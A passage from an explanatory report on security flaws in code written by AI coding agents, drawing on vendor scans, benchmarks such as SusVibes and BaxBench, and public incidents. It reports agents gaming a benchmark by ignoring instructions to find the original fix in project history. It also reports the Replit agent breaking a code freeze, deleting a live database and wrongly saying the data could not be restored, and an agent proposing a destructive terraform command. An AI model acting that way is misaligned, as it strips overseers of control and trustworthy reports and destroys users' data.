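or 36%. With ten endpoints it would be 82%, and with 200 it would be under 2%. As in that experiment, real omissions would probably cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The agent often has no written rule to follow in the first place, since most rule files don't mention security.

### Protections that agents built but didn't connect

In March, DryRun Security (2026) published a test in which three agents each built two applications from scratch. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, the agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One application was a website for tracking children's allergies and family contacts, and the other was a browser-based multiplayer racing game. The prompts described the features and gave no security guidance.

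The agents added the features through 30 pull requests, and DryRun's scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26 of them (87%). DryRun also scanned the code before the work began and after it ended. These are the numbers of issues it found:

| Application | Starting code | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy website | 9 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

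The clearest case of inconsistent protection was in the racing game. Multiplayer games often use a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so the browser and server can send each other messages at any time. It begins as an ordinary web request asking the server to switch to a WebSocket. Server software often handles this request separately from those to ordinary endpoints, so a login check attached to those endpoints doesn't run on it.

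All three agents wrote a working login check for the ordinary endpoints, but none attached it to the code that opens a WebSocket, so anyone could connect without signing in. A player who had signed in would notice nothing, and a reviewer who searched the project for a login check would find a working one and could miss that the WebSocket code doesn't use it.

The agents made the same mistake with rate limiting, which slows password guessing by capping how many requests a caller can make in a given time. Every codebase contained rate-limiting code, but no agent connected it to the application. The game's server also accepted scores and account balances from the player's browser without checking them, so a player could send a higher score.

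Simple scanners have trouble finding these flaws, because a scanner that looks for dangerous commands has nothing to match when the fault is a missing line. DryRun also makes this argument, but it has a commercial interest in doing so, since it sells a scanner that it says detects such gaps.

The same scanner produced all the figures, and DryRun had no human team build the two applications for comparison. The 30 pull requests cover only two sets of features, each built three times, so they are far from 30 independent tests. DryRun's total of 143 issues comes from 38 scans, including those before and after development, and may count some flaws more than once. The six finished applications had 53 issues in total.

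### Which flaws are common?

In July 2026, the security firm Theori published a similar test of newer models under the name of its scanner, Xint. *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* covers 28 applications. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 small ones, either link shorteners from a careful specification or message boards from a casual request. The other was Gnuboard7, a large publishing system that an AI had restructured from an older, human-written version to make it more secure.

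The scanner reported 513 distinct problems, and Theori kept 434 after checking them. These are the main types:

| Type of flaw | What can happen | 27 small applications | Large rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | A caller overloads the server or runs up its bill | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |
| Authorization | A user reads or changes something they have no right to | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
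| Sensitive data exposure | The application reveals private information | 25 (13%) | 18 (8%) |
| Weak passwords and secrets | An attacker guesses or forges a login | 18 (9%) | 0 |
| Injection | Text that a user enters runs as code or a command | 3 (2%) | 41 (17%) |

Theori expected many injection flaws, because models learn from a lot of old code that contains them, but says they "barely showed up". That is true only of the small applications; in the rewrite, injection flaws made up about a sixth of the findings.

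Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, says in an interview for Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that well-known flaws such as injection are simpler and need less context to identify and fix. Resource exhaustion is harder because the model would need the number of requests the service should handle, which may not be in the code.

Secrets were the largest source of critical findings in the small applications, accounting for 11 of the 23. A typical example is a default signing key. The server uses this key to sign the tokens that identify users, so an attacker who knows the key can create a valid token for any account. The application works normally with the default key, so testing its features won't reveal the problem.

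Xint concludes that detailed permissions work in small applications but fail as the code grows. For instance, a moderator of one message board might also be able to edit another. The difference between 11% and 28% is consistent with this, but the large group is a single application that also differs from the small ones in programming language, purpose and history. Some of its flaws may have been in the older version. More endpoints would also produce more gaps even if the agent were equally careful with each one, as in the calculation above. That alone wouldn't raise authorization's share of the findings, but it could explain much of the increase in their number.

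It is also unclear how thoroughly Theori confirmed the findings. One page describes all 434 as proven by a working demonstration of the attack, but the list of caveats says nobody ran them as live exploits. Theori sells the scanner and acknowledges having no human-written applications for comparison.

The software framework may affect security more than the coding agent does. Amplifying, which studies the decisions coding agents make, gave the same prompt to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 across 12 sessions. On the main group of tests, Claude's applications met 84.7% of the security requirements and those from Codex met 83.3%. Applications in the Python framework FastAPI scored 92% to 96%, compared with 73% to 75% for the JavaScript framework Next.js. The difference is worth testing further, but 12 sessions are too few to establish it firmly.

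### How SusVibes separates working code from secure code

Neither security firm's scan shows whether the vulnerable features worked. Academic benchmarks test functionality separately from security, so they can measure how often code that looks finished is unsafe.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 past security mistakes in open-source Python projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and accepting the result with little or no review.) They constructed each task in four steps:

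1. They found a commit in which developers had fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version just before the fix, where the feature worked but was insecure.
3. They had an agent delete the feature's code and write a request for it that described its function but not the security risk.
4. They gave the request to the agent under test and ran two sets of tests on its solution. The older tests checked that the feature worked, and the ones added with the fix checked that it was secure.

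A task entered the benchmark only if the insecure original passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed version passed both. The researchers also reviewed the security tests by hand and rewrote any that would have rejected a secure solution because it differed from the original fix.

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but the code was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. The first version of the study reported 61% and 10.5%, and these figures still circulate. None of the 12 combinations of agent and model produced working and secure code for more than 12.9% of the tasks.

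In one of the failures, the agent had to rewrite `verify_password()`, the Django function that checks a password at login. Password checks are deliberately slow, so when an account exists but has no usable password, the secure version does a pretend check that takes about as long as a real one. The agent's version returned an answer immediately in that case, so an attacker who measured response times could work out which usernames exist. A reviewer could easily take the early return for sensible, efficient code.

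Zhao and colleagues write that people who accept a solution once it passes the functional tests will leave a vulnerability in the repository around 80% of the time. That figure applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark, which all come from features that a human developer first wrote insecurely. The original developers would therefore score zero on their first attempt. The benchmark is a good test of whether agents avoid mistakes that people have made, but it can't show whether agents or people make more of them.

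### Results for newer models

Newer models do better on SusVibes, though most of their working code still fails. Endor Labs, which also sells security software, keeps a public ranking based on the benchmark. In April 2026, the leader in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was Cursor with GPT-5.5, at 84.9% for working code and 24.0% for working and secure code. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports higher security scores for two later models in Claude Code:

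| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, with memorised solutions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 46.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 41.3% |

The last column is included because the fixes are public and a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs looks for signs that an agent recalled or looked up the original fix, has a language model judge each suspicious case, and counts confirmed ones as failures. This is stricter than necessary, since a model that recalled a fix might also have worked it out. The method also affects the ranking, as Opus 5 is ahead of Fable 5.1 on security if memorised solutions count.

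Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 also comes from writing more code that works, not from a larger share of it being secure. About 43% of its working solutions were secure, compared with 44% for Opus 5. Both are roughly double the 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the original study, although Endor Labs used a slightly different set of tasks and excluded tasks with tests it considered too strict.

Endor Labs found that some newer agents ignored explicit instructions in the benchmark and got the original fix by searching the project's history. A team that looked only at the resulting code would have seen a secure solution.

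One Endor Labs task shows that people also leave gaps in otherwise sound protection. In 2018, the home-automation program Home Assistant had a login check for its web interface but served its error log as a plain file by a route that skipped the check, so anyone on the network could read it. Fable 5.1 read the code that serves plain files, concluded that it bypassed the login check, and put the log behind the check. Every other combination Endor Labs had tested failed the task.

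*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), like *SusVibes*, found a wide gap between working and secure code. Claude Fable 5 wrote working code for 410 of the 450 tasks, but only 113 of those solutions (28%) were also secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 401 working solutions, of which 111 were secure. Both models ran at their highest reasoning effort, so more thinking time alone is unlikely to close the gap.

That benchmark also gives a reason to doubt that models have solved injection. In its nine scenarios about code injection, in which an attacker gets the program to run text as code, the six models wrote code that worked 88.9% of the time, but code that both worked and was secure only 4.9% of the time. Theori's small applications may simply have had few places for this kind of flaw.

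The results also don't support a simple rule that more code means worse security. The benchmark sets each scenario at three sizes, from a single function up to a repository. On the 52 scenarios that all six models could get working at every size, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions rose from 23.1% for single functions to 42.3% for repositories, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stayed near 25%.

### BaxBench: attacking the finished program

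BaxBench tests security with attacks instead of tests taken from past fixes. In each task, a model writes a complete backend application, the part of a web service that runs on the server. The 392 tasks come from setting 28 scenarios in each of 14 frameworks. Functional tests check that the application does what the scenario describes, and the benchmark also runs attacks that security experts wrote for each scenario.

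A hypothetical service stores private notes. A functional test signs in as Anna, saves a note and reads it back. An attacker signs in as Ben and requests Anna's note. If the server returns it, the application is insecure even though it passes the functional test.

An application that withstands BaxBench's attacks may still have other flaws, so the benchmark's scores are an upper limit on how much of the code is secure. The same is true of SusVibes, which averages 3.5 security tests per task.

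*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) reports the most recent scores. Without any security instructions, a model that received the request directly wrote 26 working applications out of 28, and 17 of those 26 withstood every attack. In two further runs with a coding agent, 16 of 23 and 18 of 24 working applications did. Across the three runs, about 70% of the working applications were secure by this measure, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1 on SusVibes.

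The gap is probably due more to the tasks than to the models. BaxBench tasks involve building small new applications, while SusVibes uses features that a developer has already got wrong in large projects. Each BaxBench run here also used only one framework, so the result is weak evidence about the other twelve.

Benchmarks become less reliable as their tasks enter training data. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) addresses this by using GPT-5 to write new scenarios, tests and attacks. Its first set has 40 scenarios.

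### Do written security rules help?

Written rules make the working code more secure, but the agent may then produce less code that works. Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of instruction with SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4:

| Instruction | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| A general reminder to consider security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Choose the likely weaknesses from a list, then write the code | 50.0% | 14.5% |
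| Avoid this specific type of weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even when the agent was given the exact type of weakness to avoid, it produced only about six additional secure solutions across 186 tasks. Some insecure solutions became secure, but others stopped working. When the agent chose weakness types from the list, it picked an average of seven per task, although a typical task had only one, and it still often missed the right one.

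The BaxBench runs of October 2026 have the same pattern. They compared no instructions with two kinds of security guidance. In one condition, a tool supplied written security requirements from a general collection. In the other, the prompt contained reminders written to match the benchmark's own attacks. Each cell shows how many of the 28 applications worked and how many of those were also secure:

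| Run | No instructions | General requirements | Reminders matched to the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, FastAPI | 26 working, 17 secure | 21 working, 18 secure | 27 working, 23 secure |
| Agent, FastAPI | 23 working, 16 secure | 18 working, 15 secure | 22 working, 20 secure |
| Agent, Flask | 24 working, 18 secure | 19 working, 16 secure | 18 working, 15 secure |

With the general requirements, the share of working applications that were secure rose from 70% to 84%. But 15 fewer applications worked, so the number that were both working and secure fell slightly, from 51 to 49. A team that cares mostly about not releasing a vulnerable application might still accept that tradeoff, since a broken feature is usually easier to notice than an insecure one.

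The matched reminders did better overall, producing 58 secure, working applications. But they are unrealistic, because a developer who knew which attacks to expect could write tests for them. The runs are small, and the Flask results showed the opposite, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Neither experiment tested a security rule placed among dozens of other rules in an AGENTS.md, which is how most agents would receive one. Voria and colleagues checked too few such rules in real commits to show whether agents follow them. The best-supported advice is to name the protection a feature needs and test for it automatically, instead of telling the agent to write secure code.

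### Is human-written code any safer?

The best-known comparison is now mostly of historical interest. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Some had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model that has little in common with today's agent of the same name. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts tended to write safer code.

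Other experiments have not consistently found such a large effect on the code. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which memory errors easily become security flaws. Students with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. The two studies used different tasks and languages, and in both, the assistant only suggested code, which people had to fit into the program themselves.

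The finding about misplaced confidence has held up somewhat better. Participants in the silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were also overconfident, but every group worked with an agent, so the experiment can't show that the agent caused the overconfidence.

Comparisons of real pull requests favour human authors but are harder to interpret. Xint cites one by CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, in which AI-written pull requests had 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones. Developers may give agents different work from their own, and a review tool's comments are not confirmed faults. A fair test would have agents and professional developers build the same features, then run the same attacks on both sets of code.

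### What public incidents add

Incidents show how a flaw or a careless command can cause real damage, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people gave an agent the same access and lost nothing. Dramatic failures are also more likely to become public, and undiscovered vulnerabilities don't appear in any list of incidents.

The following cases all come from first-hand accounts. Two involve a command that an agent ran rather than code that a developer accepted unread. They belong here because developers often approve an agent's actions with as little attention as they give its code.

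### Replit: a code freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people write and run programs in a browser. He posted publicly about the work as he went. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and had repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

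The freeze was a text instruction that nothing in the system enforced. The agent could reach the live database with the same access it used for development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically. With that separation, an agent that ignored the freeze could have damaged only the test data.

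Some of the best-known details are unreliable. Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but an agent's confession is weak evidence of what caused its behavior. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked, so the incident was less destructive than the first reports suggested. The public record is mainly posts and screenshots, which don't show everything in the agent's prompt when it ran the command.

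### Moltbook: a public key without the rule that makes it safe

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written a line of its code. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could read and change its live database.

Moltbook stored its data in Supabase, a database service that web pages can contact directly using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. This is safe only if the database also has row-level security, rules that limit which rows each user may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules. According to Wiz, this exposed about 1.5 million access tokens belonging to agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages. An attacker could have used a token to post as the agent it belonged to.

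Moltbook's repair took only a few hours, but each partial fix left the site open in another place. Moltbook first blocked access to some of the tables. Wiz then found that outsiders could still alter posts, and after another fix, Wiz found more exposed tables.

Wiz examined the running site, not the sessions in which an agent wrote the code, so it can't show whether the agent left out the rules, whether it warned Schlicht and he ignored the warning, or whether someone later switched the rules off. People had made the same mistake with such databases long before coding agents existed. It is also unclear whether anyone else copied the data before the fix.

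### DataTalks.Club: a destructive command that sounded reasonable

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with free courses on data and machine learning. His March 2026 post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, describes an accident in late February. He was using Claude Code to set up a second website on Amazon's cloud service with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases according to a written description. Claude had advised keeping the two sites apart, but he had decided to put them in the same setup.

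Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and the file was still on the old one, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed yet and began creating duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. He also supplied the old state file, which the agent then loaded.

The agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying it would be a cleaner way to delete what Terraform had created. This sounded sensible, and Grigorev let it go ahead. But Terraform was now using the old state file, which described the live course site, so the command deleted that site's database and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored the data about a day later.

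The failure was in Grigorev's review of the command. Neither tool malfunctioned, and the agent didn't break a written rule. Terraform can list everything it is about to delete, and that list would have included the course database. Deletion protection, a setting that makes the cloud service refuse to delete a database, would also have stopped the command.

Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent. Arguably, the agent also should have noticed that the state file listed far more than the duplicates and asked before destroying anything. He has since turned on deletion protection, and he now reviews Terraform's plans and runs destructive commands himself.
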